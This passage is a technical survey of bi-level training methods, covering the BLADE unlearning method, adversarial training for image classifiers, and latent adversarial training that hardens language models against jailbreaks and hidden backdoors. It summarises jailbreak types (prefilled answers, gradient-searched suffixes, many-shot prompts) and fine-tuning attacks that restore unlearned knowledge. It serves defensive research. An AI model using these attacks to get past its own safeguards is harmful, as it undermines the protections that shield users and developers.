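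If the model instead has two weights, a and b, with a retain loss of (a − 1)² and a forget loss of (a + b)², the retain loss does not depend on b. The points (1, 0) and (1, −1) therefore both minimise the retain loss, and (1, −1) also has a forget loss of zero. The solution is (1, −1) whichever loss is the inner problem, because changing b lets the model forget without raising the retain loss.

Gradients can conflict in this second case too. A forgetting step from (1, 0) lowers both weights equally. After that step, the retain and forget gradients have a cosine of −0.71 until the model has forgotten, even though a perfect solution exists. The negative cosines that Reisizadeh and colleagues measured therefore do not prove that forgetting must worsen performance on the retained data.

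Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, study models with enough weights to fit their training data exactly in many different ways. The original model already minimises the retain loss, but it also fits the forget set, so a low retain loss alone cannot define unlearning. In their formulation, the inner problem minimises the retain loss and the outer problem selects the simplest minimiser, for example the one with the smallest weights. Their algorithm looks for weight changes orthogonal to the gradients of the model's outputs on retain data, which leave those outputs unchanged to first order.

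How freely a model can change depends heavily on what the developer means by preservation. Each output the developer wants to keep removes at most one direction in which the weights can change. Preserving the probability of every word in 3,600 answers, each 50 words long, imposes 180,000 constraints, which leaves over 99.9% of the directions free in a model with a billion weights. Preserving the whole distribution over a 128,000-word vocabulary at every position in those answers would impose about 23 billion constraints, more than the model has weights.

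*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports that overparameterisation improved performance on unlearning tests. But a parameter change that does not affect performance on the retain set can still damage abilities the set does not cover, such as answering harmless questions about the Challenger Deep, which unlearned models got wrong.

### How BLADE works

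BLADE freezes the original weights and trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA). Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W₀. This product has a rank of only 8 or 16, which limits how unlearning can change the model. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider a benefit because it makes mistakes easy to reverse. A developer who publishes the weights would have to merge the adapters into them first, because otherwise users could also switch the adapters off.

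Before training, BLADE multiplies the model's average retain loss on a few batches by a preset factor to get the budget ε. Each round then has five steps:

1. Take K = 3 plain gradient steps that lower the cross-entropy on retain batches.
2. Compute the clamped entropy loss L on a forget batch.
3. Measure the retain loss on a fresh batch and subtract ε to get the excess e.
4. Take one step with the Adam optimiser to lower L + λe + (ρ/2) max(0, e)².
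5. Update the multiplier λ.

The loss in step 4 is an augmented Lagrangian, which enforces a constraint through a multiplier and a quadratic penalty on violations. The multiplier λ starts at 1, and the penalty weight ρ is 0.1. λ rises by ρe when the retain loss is over budget and falls by only a tenth of ρ|e| when it is under budget.

λ does come down again, though slowly, so this is not the permanent ratchet that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe. A batch that exceeds the budget by 0.5 raises λ by 0.05, and ten batches that are 0.5 under budget cancel the rise. If the excesses and shortfalls are equally large, λ holds steady when one batch in eleven is over budget, compared with one in two under a symmetric rule. BLADE thus keeps adding protection until violations are rare, even if some of them are only noise from small batches.

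The paper also states that BLADE never penalises a retain loss below the budget. This is true of the quadratic term but not of λe, whose gradient is λ times the retain gradient both above and below the budget. While λ is positive, every outer step therefore also trains the model on retain data. The published update rule for λ has no floor at zero, so if the retain loss stayed under budget for long enough, λ could in principle become negative and reward a higher retain loss.

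If the retain loss exceeds twice the budget after an outer step, BLADE takes up to nine extra repair steps. Training ends when the forget loss has almost stopped changing or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

### Two loops that share one set of weights

BLADE alternates between two loops rather than solving a nested problem. Both loops update the same adapters, and each starts where the other stopped. The forgetting step uses the ordinary gradient at the current weights, not a hypergradient, so it does not account for the effect of the repair that follows.

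In the one-weight example, true nesting with preservation inside gives t = 1. Alternating three small repair steps with one forgetting step at the same learning rate settles near t = 0.5, the minimum of a weighted sum in which the retain loss counts three times as much as the forget loss. In general, alternating K small repair steps with one forgetting step approximately minimises a weighted sum, so preservation gets a larger or smaller weight rather than strict priority. The retain loss's weight relative to the forget loss is K times the ratio of the repair learning rate to the forgetting learning rate.

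In the two-weight example, alternating between forgetting and repair reaches the perfect solution, (1, −1), because both gradients are zero there. But it is inefficient because each forgetting step changes a and b equally, and the repair then undoes part of the change in a. If a fraction r of that change survives the repair, the hypergradient multiplies the forgetting gradient for a by r and leaves the gradient for b unchanged. With r = 0.1, a developer who anticipated the repair would do nearly all the forgetting by changing b, the free direction.

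BLADE's settings suggest that r is close to 1 in practice. The repair steps use a learning rate of 0.0002, so if the clipping of gradients to length 1 applies to them, three steps move the adapters by at most 0.0006. The forgetting step uses Adam, which rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, 0.00003 for the seven-billion-weight models. Across more than ten million adapter weights, that is a total distance of about 0.1, over 150 times as far. Noisy gradients shorten Adam's steps, and distance is only a rough guide to the effect on the loss, but three such repair steps still seem unlikely to undo much of a forgetting step. The two learning rates are not comparable because they belong to different optimisers, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe the inner one as faster.

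### The argument for repairing first

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues make preservation the inner problem in BLADE because, they argue, forgetting is destructive. They add that forgotten and retained knowledge share the same internal representations, and that one outer preservation step could not reliably reverse the damage from several unopposed forgetting steps. But BLADE's clamped entropy loss stops driving forgetting once entropy reaches its target, which weakens the case for this order.

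For the shared representations, they cite *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which divides the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set and more distant ones. If an image classifier has to forget one subclass, for instance, the closely related examples are the other images in the same broader class. Forgetting harms performance on these examples most, and an average over the whole retain set can hide the harm.

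The same work shows that repair can undo forgetting. After the forgetting phase, Cheng and colleagues trained on the closely related examples while removing any component of each update that would change the average loss on the forget set. That average stayed stable, but accuracy on the forget set rose steadily. The model had relearned the forget examples most similar to the retained ones, while higher losses on the others kept the average the same. Preventing this required an extra penalty on changes in the distribution of losses across the forget set. Repeating repair several times per forgetting step is therefore risky. BLADE has some protection because its forgetting loss applies to each word separately and takes effect again when a word's entropy falls below the target.

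The number of inner steps is also a design choice. OFMU takes five ascent steps in a row, so the objection applies to it. BLUR has no inner loop and combines both gradients in every step, so it never takes a run of unopposed forgetting steps.

### PDU and the benchmark results

BLADE's closest competitor is primal-dual unlearning (PDU), Entesari and colleagues' method for capping the retain loss. PDU has no inner loop. After a warm-up with a fixed multiplier, it alternates between one step on the weights and one update of the multiplier. The multiplier rises and falls at the same rate and cannot go below zero.

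PDU's forget loss is the squared gap between the largest logit and the average logit. Entesari and colleagues call this loss bounded, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call it unbounded. It has a lower bound of zero, which it reaches when all logits are equal, but no upper bound. More importantly, unlike BLADE's loss, it has no early stopping point. In the earlier example of a single-word answer with a probability of 0.9, the loss pushes the answer's logit down with a strength of about 25. At a probability of 0.36, where clamped entropy stops, the strength is still about 20.

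Entesari and colleagues warn against excessive forgetting, but their own method, PDU, seems prone to it. They tested it on a three-billion-weight model that had to forget 10% of TOFU's authors. The model's forgetting score was 0.914, against 0.694 for a model retrained without those authors. Its utility rose slightly, from 0.660 to 0.680, but its fluency, as scored by a language model, fell from 9.8 to 7.8 out of 10.

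Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that PDU's retain loss kept oscillating during training. This is a known risk when a multiplier reacts with a delay, because the multiplier keeps rising until the model is back within budget, and by then it is too high. In the one-weight example with a budget of 0.25, the correct multiplier is 3. With small steps, training overshoots this value and oscillates around it whenever the multiplier's learning rate is more than 16 times the weight's. With BLADE, the retain loss typically spiked once, and the raised multiplier then kept training smooth.

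The table gives results from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, averaged over five random seeds. The score is a harmonic mean of retained performance and measures of forgetting, so one bad component lowers it sharply.

| Task | Retrained model | BLADE | PDU | BLUR with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget 1%, one billion weights | 0.655 | 0.808 | 0.690 | 0.417 |
| TOFU, forget 10%, one billion weights | 0.677 | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.154 |
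| TOFU, forget 10%, three billion weights | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.502 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.739 | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.742 |
| MUSE-News | 0.660 | 0.544 | 0.577 | 0.478 |

The score rewards forgetting beyond what retraining achieves, so BLADE beats the retrained model on every task in the table except MUSE-News. On the 10% task with the smaller model, BLADE gives the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.009, compared with 0.116 for the retrained model. BLADE sometimes answers questions about forgotten material with strings that are not language. Its developers prefer this to a plausible falsehood and suggest replacing such output with a standard refusal.

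They also tested BLADE on KnowUndo, a benchmark for removing copyrighted and private material that a model has learned through fine-tuning. On private material, BLADE scored 0.605 and PDU 0.546. BLADE removed 81% of the model's recall of the target content while keeping 87% of its performance on retained content. The copyright result is weaker evidence, because BLADE's leading score of 0.477 is barely above the 0.456 the model scored before unlearning.

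The trade-off between the two orders is clearest on MUSE-News. BLUR reduced the score for knowledge of the forget set to 0.302, close to the retrained model's 0.324, but its score on the retain set fell to 0.274. BLADE scored 0.490 on the retain set, near the retrained model's 0.552, but still scored 0.545 on the forget set.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that the two sets are unusually entangled because both consist of BBC articles. Their word-frequency profiles have a similarity of 0.957, compared with 0.391 for the MUSE-Books sets. However, they share fewer names of people, places and organisations than the MUSE-Books sets do. KnowUndo's private material has by far the largest overlap in names, and BLADE led the comparison on that material.

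Two stress tests on MUSE-News compared BLADE with PDU. One used up to four times as much material to forget, and the other made four unlearning requests in succession. BLADE's score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552. PDU's score fell to 0.005 with four times as much material and to 0.02 after the second request. Entesari and colleagues had left repeated requests as an open question.

BLADE stabilises at a modest level. The same formula gives 0.43 for the original model before any unlearning, based on measurements that Reisizadeh and colleagues published, so BLADE closes about half the gap to the retrained model's 0.660. The tests also do not show which feature prevented a collapse, since BLADE and PDU differ in their forget losses, multiplier rules and use of adapters.

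BLADE takes longer to train but needs less memory. On MUSE-Books, it took 112 minutes and 19 gigabytes, compared with 75 minutes and 40 gigabytes for PDU and 96 minutes and 79 gigabytes for BLUR. On the 10% TOFU task with the smaller model, BLADE took about 13 minutes and PDU took about two. The memory saving comes from the adapters, which other methods could use too.

### Which parts of BLADE do the work

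Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time on MUSE-Books, using a single random seed. Lower is better in the two forget columns.

| Version | Forget-set knowledge | Verbatim recall of forget set | Retain-set knowledge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| No inner loop | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.631 | 0.819 |
| Levels swapped | 0.372 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.506 |
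| No adapters, all weights trained | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| No constraint | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |

Removing the inner loop of repair steps lowered the score by only 0.004, less than the variation of about 0.01 between seeds. Removing the constraint while keeping the inner loop cut retain-set knowledge from 0.658 to 0.092. On this benchmark, then, protecting the model required the constraint but not the inner loop.

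This fits the estimate that BLADE's repair steps are very small, as does a separate sweep in which changing the inner learning rate 200-fold moved the score by at most 0.07 on any of three benchmarks. On MUSE-News, however, three repair steps consistently did better than none across eight budget settings, though six gave no further gain. The inner loop may therefore matter more when the two sets are hard to separate.

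Swapping the levels lowered the score sharply because the model failed to forget and could still reproduce much of the text word for word. According to the argument for repairing first, forgetting in the inner loop should have ruined retention, but retain-set knowledge hardly changed.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that the multiplier grew without limit in this run, so the retain constraint suppressed forgetting. Step sizes may also have contributed. If the swapped version kept the same optimisers, it used tiny plain gradient steps for forgetting and Adam's much larger steps for retention. A fair test of the order would tune the step sizes and the constraint separately for each arrangement.

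### Conflicting reports about the order

Reisizadeh and colleagues also considered both orders and came to the opposite conclusion. They write that making preservation the inner problem was a poor choice "both conceptually and numerically" on the datasets they tested, but they give no figures.

Both experimental findings could be correct, because swapping the levels produces a different algorithm in each case. A swapped BLUR would remove the component of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. In the one-weight example, this removes the whole forget gradient, so the model never forgets anything. BLADE, by contrast, allows movement along the retain gradient within its budget.

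The two papers also report different performance for BLUR, even though both used it with NPO on the same one-billion-parameter TOFU model, with the same learning rate, batch size, NPO setting and number of epochs.

| Model utility after BLUR with NPO | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Toufikuzzaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forget 5% | 0.52 | 0.518 ± 0.02 |
| Forget 10% | 0.55 | 0.089 ± 0.14 |

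The results for the 5% task agree almost exactly. On the 10% task, bad luck with one or two seeds cannot explain the gap, because all five runs ended well below 0.55. Five values with a mean of 0.089 and a standard deviation of 0.14 cannot include one above about 0.38.

Training length is one possible explanation. Ten passes over the forget set take about 62 steps on the 5% task and 125 on the 10% task, so a collapse late in training might affect only the larger task. In their MUSE experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues evaluated their models after unlearning and reported the best one. If they did the same for TOFU, they could have chosen a model from before the collapse.

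BLADE's large lead over BLUR on the 10% task is thus partly due to a failure that the original paper did not report. The 5% task gives a better comparison because the two papers agree on BLUR's utility there. BLADE still did better, with a utility of 0.597 compared with BLUR's 0.518, and an average probability for the forgotten answers of 0.015 compared with 0.475. But the methods differ in too many other ways for this to show which order is better.

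### Weakness to relearning

BLADE resists users who can only send prompts. On the 1% TOFU task, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tried two prompt templates designed to overcome refusals, which recovered 2.5% of the forgotten answers from BLADE, 8.7% from PDU and 22.5% from ordinary NPO. BLADE did less well on a privacy test like the one in MUSE, scoring between 50 and 88, where 0 is ideal. The researchers interpret positive scores as showing no leakage, but a large positive score can also reveal that someone has altered how the model treats this material.

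Fine-tuning the unlearned models defeated both BLADE and PDU. After one pass over the forget set, BLADE's score fell by 69% on average and PDU's by 61%. The averages cover two model sizes and three TOFU tasks, with one seed each. This relearning attack requires access to the weights and the original forget data, though similar material from elsewhere might also work.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest adding an adversarial objective, aimed at the attacker, to the outer level so that training continues beyond erasure and leaves a safety margin. As a first approximation, they propose two entropy targets, one for words closely entangled with retained knowledge and one for the rest.

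That approximation does not model an attacker. To measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore an answer, the outer loss would have to simulate that fine-tuning from the released weights. The attack would then be a second inner problem alongside the repair loop, and the forgetting step would have to account for its own effect on the attack's outcome. BLADE's alternating loops do not account for this effect even for repair.

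## Simulated attacks on inputs and activations

BLADE has no attacker in either loop. The attacker that takes the least compute to add can change a model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, or the activations inside a language model, but not the weights. Such an attack takes a few gradient steps and leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can simulate a new one for every batch of training data.

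### One iteration of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard min-max form:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a budget that the literature writes as 8/255. One training iteration has five steps:

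1. Start each image in the batch at a random point within the permitted range.
2. Compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Clip any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the perturbed images, and take an ordinary descent step.

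Steps 1 to 4 are projected gradient ascent, which most papers call PGD. They make each iteration use about eight times as much compute as in normal training.

The inner loss has many local maxima, so the ascent might easily miss the worst perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. The researchers conjectured that a model that withstands PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies on gradients.

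Their larger network, trained normally, classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly but only 3.5% after a 20-step attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%. A model trained against a single large step classified 95.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack but none under the 20-step attack.

### When the defender can ignore the attacker's reaction

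Step 5 treats the perturbation as a constant, although an attacker would choose a different one if the weights changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. Let φ(θ) be the highest value of g(θ, δ) over a closed and bounded set of perturbations, and suppose that the gradient of g with respect to θ is continuous in both variables. If only one perturbation δ∗ reaches the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ∗)

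The indirect term in the hypergradient formula multiplies each pixel's movement, as the weights change, by that pixel's effect on the loss. At an exact maximum one of these two factors is zero, so the term vanishes. A pixel that the attacker has pushed to its limit normally stays there when the weights change slightly. A pixel strictly inside its range has no first-order effect on the loss, because otherwise the attacker would have moved it further.

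If several perturbations tie for the maximum, the worst-case loss φ usually has a kink there, and so no gradient. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a step against the gradient of the loss at any one of these perturbations lowers φ. They proved that moving along this gradient raises φ, but then assumed that moving the opposite way lowers it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which the step raises φ at any learning rate.

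Training against only one attack can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both zero, and two attacks whose losses are 1 + 2u + v and 1 − 2u + v. Both losses start at 1. The gradient for the first attack is (2, 1), so a step of 0.1 against it moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1). The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses. This is a step against the average of the two gradients, which a defender who has found only one attack cannot compute.

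Exact ties are rare, but a near-tie does the same harm when the step is large compared with the gap between the losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed estimating the best direction from several attacks at once, which made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10. They found that ordinary PGD training, which remains the standard method, still gave better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common design, and they say current theory cannot explain why.

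An attack that stops too early causes a different error. Suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2. The attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which gives a worst-case loss of θ²/2 with slope θ. If the attacker gets only halfway, to δ = θ/2, a defender who treats δ as constant computes a slope of θ/2, half the true value. Including the attacker's reaction, meaning how δ changes with θ, gives 0.75θ. If the attacker gets 90% of the way, the slope is 0.9θ without the reaction and 0.99θ with it. The reaction term therefore matters most for weak attacks, which is when developers usually omit it to save time.

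In this example the defender's step is at least in the right direction. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the outer step can be misleading when the attack is far from optimal, and notes that in practice people stop the inner loop early anyway. Mądry and colleagues point out that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the attack found is the worst one. This guarantees progress against that attack but does not cover stronger attacks outside that region, and the model trained on one-step attacks had no protection against those.

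### An attacker with a separate loss

Danskin's theorem requires both players to use the same loss, which can make the simulated attacker weaker. Robey and colleagues compare two outcomes of an attack on a classifier with ten classes. The first might leave the correct class with a probability of 11% and every other class with 10% or less, so the classifier is still right even though the cross-entropy is 2.2. The second might leave the correct class at 49% and a wrong one at 51%, which is a misclassification with a cross-entropy of only 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first outcome and so fails to make the classifier err.

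In a bi-level problem, the attacker can instead maximise the margin, which is the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the model gives the wrong class a higher logit. The attacker runs a separate ascent for each wrong class and keeps the best result. Against a network trained with PGD, ten steps of the margin attack reduced accuracy to 43.6%, while 40 steps of PGD reduced it only to 45.9%. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture was therefore roughly right for this network, though the margin attack still found a few more errors.

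Training against the margin attack improved clean accuracy but left robustness almost unchanged. At its best checkpoint, the model classified 85.4% of clean images correctly and 44.3% under a strong version of PGD, compared with 83.7% and 44.4% after ordinary PGD training. The method requires nine attacks per image instead of one.

When the attacker and defender optimise different losses, the term for the attacker's reaction no longer drops out of the defender's gradient, even when the attacker solves the inner problem exactly. At that solution, changing a pixel strictly inside its allowed range has no first-order effect on the margin, but it can still change the cross-entropy that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues' algorithm omits the reaction term.

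### FAST-BAT

Zhang and colleagues include the reaction in FAST-BAT, the method from their 2022 work on fast adversarial training. They started from FAST-AT, a cheap method that replaces the seven-step attack with one large step from a random start z. They showed that this step exactly solves a simplified inner problem:

minimise (δ − z)ᵀs + (λ/2)‖δ − z‖² over the permitted δ

Here s contains the signs of the attack loss's gradient at z. The first term is a linear approximation of the attack loss that keeps only those signs, and the second keeps the attack near its starting point, z. The solution is z − s/λ, clipped to the permitted range, so 1/λ is the attacker's step size. Small changes in the defender's weights almost never flip a sign, so this attacker does not react to them, and FAST-AT loses nothing by treating the attack as fixed when it updates the weights. FAST-AT's weakness is that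 this problem is a crude model of an attacker.

FAST-BAT replaces the signs with the gradient itself. The attack becomes

δ∗ = clip(z − ∇ℓ(z)/λ)

where ℓ is the attack loss. This perturbation changes smoothly with the weights except where a pixel reaches its limit. For pixels strictly inside their limits, the Jacobian is −1/λ times the mixed second derivatives of ℓ. For pixels at a limit, it is zero. Zhang and colleagues obtain this closed form by assuming that ℓ has no curvature in the pixels, which is roughly true of ReLU networks. Including the curvature raised accuracy under attack only from 48.8% to 49.1%, and training took about a third longer.

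If the attack loss is the negated training loss, the reaction term has a simple interpretation. It equals the gradient, with respect to the weights, of

(1/2λ)‖∇δ L‖², counting only pixels inside their limits

FAST-BAT therefore penalises the model for being sensitive to pixels that the attacker could still push further. At 8/255, the published settings give this reaction term about 0.5% of its weight in the exact hypergradient, because λ is 0.051 and the term's learning rate is 0.1λ times the main one. The term works more like a small, tuned penalty on sensitivity than a full account of the attacker's reaction.

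Robey and colleagues object that FAST-BAT is not strictly a bi-level problem, because its inner loss depends on the random start as well as the weights. This is correct for any single start, but a developer can average over starts just as they average over training images.

The table shows the means and standard deviations over ten runs on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. For each model, the attacks were the same size in training and testing. AutoAttack is a standard test that combines four attacks. FAST-AT-GA is FAST-AT with a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image.

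| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT | 82.39 ± 0.14 | 41.87 ± 0.15 | 44.15 ± 7.27 | 12.49 ± 0.33 | 23.1 |
| FAST-AT-GA | 79.71 ± 0.24 | 43.24 ± 0.27 | 58.29 ± 1.32 | 17.97 ± 0.33 | 75.3 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97 ± 0.41 | 41.73 ± 0.20 | 68.04 ± 0.30 | 15.40 ± 0.29 | – |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97 ± 0.12 | 45.19 ± 0.12 | 68.16 ± 0.25 | 18.79 ± 0.24 | 61.4 |

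A second table in the paper gives a larger deviation, 0.44, for the clean accuracy of FAST-AT and FAST-AT-GA at 8/255, but this does not affect the comparison.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, FAST-BAT was 3.3 points more robust than FAST-AT, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower and it took 2.7 times as long. At 16/255, FAST-AT became erratic because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during training. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that FAST-BAT's clean accuracy was 9.9 points higher than FAST-AT-GA's. But plain two-step PGD had the same clean accuracy as FAST-BAT, so that gain does not require a hypergradient. FAST-BAT was 3.4 points more robust than two-step PGD.

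These results are from 2022 and used a small network, and much larger networks have since done far better. In Robey and colleagues' comparison, the best model correctly classified 70.7% of test images under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places what appears to be the same model fifth on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, where a still larger network ranks first. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, the newest from 2024, which suggests that progress on this benchmark has slowed. A model in the top five still misclassifies nearly three in ten images under these small changes.

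### Attacks on a language model's activations

Projected gradient ascent does not carry over directly to prompts because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change gradually. R2D2, an adversarial training method for language models, searches for harmful prompt suffixes one word fragment at a time. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs about 6,600 times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training.

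Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the search by attacking the activations, which are continuous. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream, the running sum of hidden states to which each layer adds its output. In their main experiments, the attacker perturbs four layers spread through the network, and only at prompt positions. The attack budget is a limit on the length of the perturbation at each layer.

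Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer r and a refusal c. The attacker's loss and the defender's loss, both computed with the perturbation in place, are:

attack = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

defence = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

The attacker minimises the defender's loss with the two answers swapped, instead of maximising the original loss. This makes the attack much stronger when the model already refuses reliably. Suppose the harmful answer is a single word with probability P = 1%. The gradient of the attack loss with respect to that word's logit has magnitude 0.99. If the attacker maximised the defence loss, the gradient would have magnitude only 0.01, because log(1 − P) barely changes while P is small.

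The exchange also gives the attacker a definite target. Without one, an attacker can raise the defence loss a long way by making the refusal unlikely, even if the model then produces gibberish. Earlier versions of LAT had this weakness because their attackers only steered away from the desired answer. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, training against untargeted attacks protected models about as well as training against targeted ones from some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse), but much less well from others.

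The outer problem adds a preservation term to the defence loss. This term uses harmless conversations and unperturbed activations, and is either the cross-entropy on good answers or the KL divergence from the original model. Danskin's theorem does not cover this method because the attack and defence losses are not exact opposites, so an update that holds the perturbation fixed is a first-order approximation.

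The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three seeds. The compliance row shows how often the model answered harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. The last four rows show how often attacks succeeded.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
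| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search for a suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The simulated attacks made the model more robust on all four tests but took about nine times as much computation as refusal training. The final column combines LAT with attacks on the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so its results can't be attributed to LAT alone. The success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes reported by their automatic grader were false positives. They also found working jailbreaks by hand.

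Activation attacks correspond less closely to the real threat than pixel attacks do. A budget of 8/255 limits changes that someone could make to an image, but a user who only sends prompts cannot edit activations, so the real threat doesn't determine how far the simulated attacker should be allowed to move them. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limit by trying different values. The simulated attack stands in for prompts that produce similar activations, and a model that resists it may still fail on prompts that produce different ones.

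The same indirectness helps when the developer doesn't know what the attack will look like. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the trigger phrases. One model's responses to prompts containing the trigger averaged −12.9 on a reward model that scores safety. Standard preference training raised this to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. For prompts without the trigger, the average was almost the same with LAT (4.3) as with standard preference training alone (4.4).

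### What the preservation term buys

Mądry and colleagues' method has no preservation term, yet the classifier keeps most of its accuracy on clean images. The attacker's options include leaving the image unperturbed, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore also limits errors on clean images. This limit is loose, and a small network may not be able to classify both clean and perturbed images well. Their narrower network lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy, compared with 7.9 for the one with layers ten times as wide, and some very small networks learned to give every image the same label.

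Adding a separate loss on clean images does not necessarily preserve more clean accuracy. TRADES, another image defence, adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a penalty for changing predictions under attack. In Robey and colleagues' tests, its clean accuracy was 81.6%, two points below that of PGD training. The separate term lets the developer choose the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, and these tests favoured robustness by weighting the penalty five times as heavily as the clean loss.

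Latent adversarial training (LAT) needs a preservation term because its defence loss covers only harmful requests. A model that refused everything could minimise this loss. Only the preservation term, which is computed on harmless conversations, directly discourages the model from refusing everything.

LAT slightly lowered MMLU scores. On Llama-3-8B, the score fell by 2.6 points relative to refusal training, with a standard error of 0.9. When Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to unlearning methods, it fell by 1.7 points for the Harry Potter books and 1.2 points for RMU on hazardous knowledge. In the backdoor experiments, it fell by less than one point.

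The effect on over-refusal is harder to judge. On Llama-2-7B, compliance with harmless requests fell from 97.6% to 93.6% after refusal training, and to 96.2% when training also included embedding and latent attacks. The standard errors were 3.5 and 1.6 points, so the smaller drop could be chance. The test counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so it misses evasive or unhelpful answers that don't use them.

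The main experiments include no run without a preservation term, so its exact contribution is unknown. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report that interleaving training on harmless data was key to keeping LAT stable, and that KL divergence generally preserved the more capable model's abilities better than cross-entropy did. They suggest that cross-entropy can lower a good model's quality towards that of the harmless answers in the dataset.

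Later work has paid more attention to the choice of harmless data. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) deletes the direction in a model's activations that carries refusal and trains the model to refuse without it. Its preservation data include harmless questions that look dangerous, to train directly against indiscriminate refusal. The original model writes all the training answers, so the model being trained does not have to imitate another model's style. Equal weights on safety and preservation gave the best trade-off.

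A developer can also preserve ability by limiting the defence loss. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses attacks on word embeddings and stops training on the safety and utility losses once they are low enough. This resembles the clamp in BLADE's forgetting loss. The paper measures ability by how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length. Such a test can detect a decline in writing quality that multiple-choice questions would miss.

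### Successors to latent adversarial training

Much of the work in 2026 adapts LAT to use fewer computing resources or different data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains the defence with low-rank updates instead of updating all the weights. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies LAT to statements from a personality questionnaire. The attacker pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements, and the defender trains it to keep disagreeing.

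In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) object that LAT assumes all harmful activations lie within a fixed distance of the normal ones. They instead train the first third of the network's layers as the attacker and the second third as the defender. In the attack phase, the early layers learn to represent harmful requests in ways that again produce the original harmful answers. In the defence phase, the middle layers learn to treat those requests like harmless ones. The phases alternate, and both include a KL term on harmless instructions.

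This attacker can move activations as far as its layers allow, but its changes stay in the model. Both players therefore need a preservation term, or damage from the attack phase would carry over into the finished model. The method blocked over 99% of attacks from a gradient search over prompt words. Against an opponent with full control of the word embeddings, it blocked more attacks than the baselines did against one that controlled only 1/32 of each embedding's dimensions. The baselines did not include LAT, so it is unclear how much the new attacker adds.

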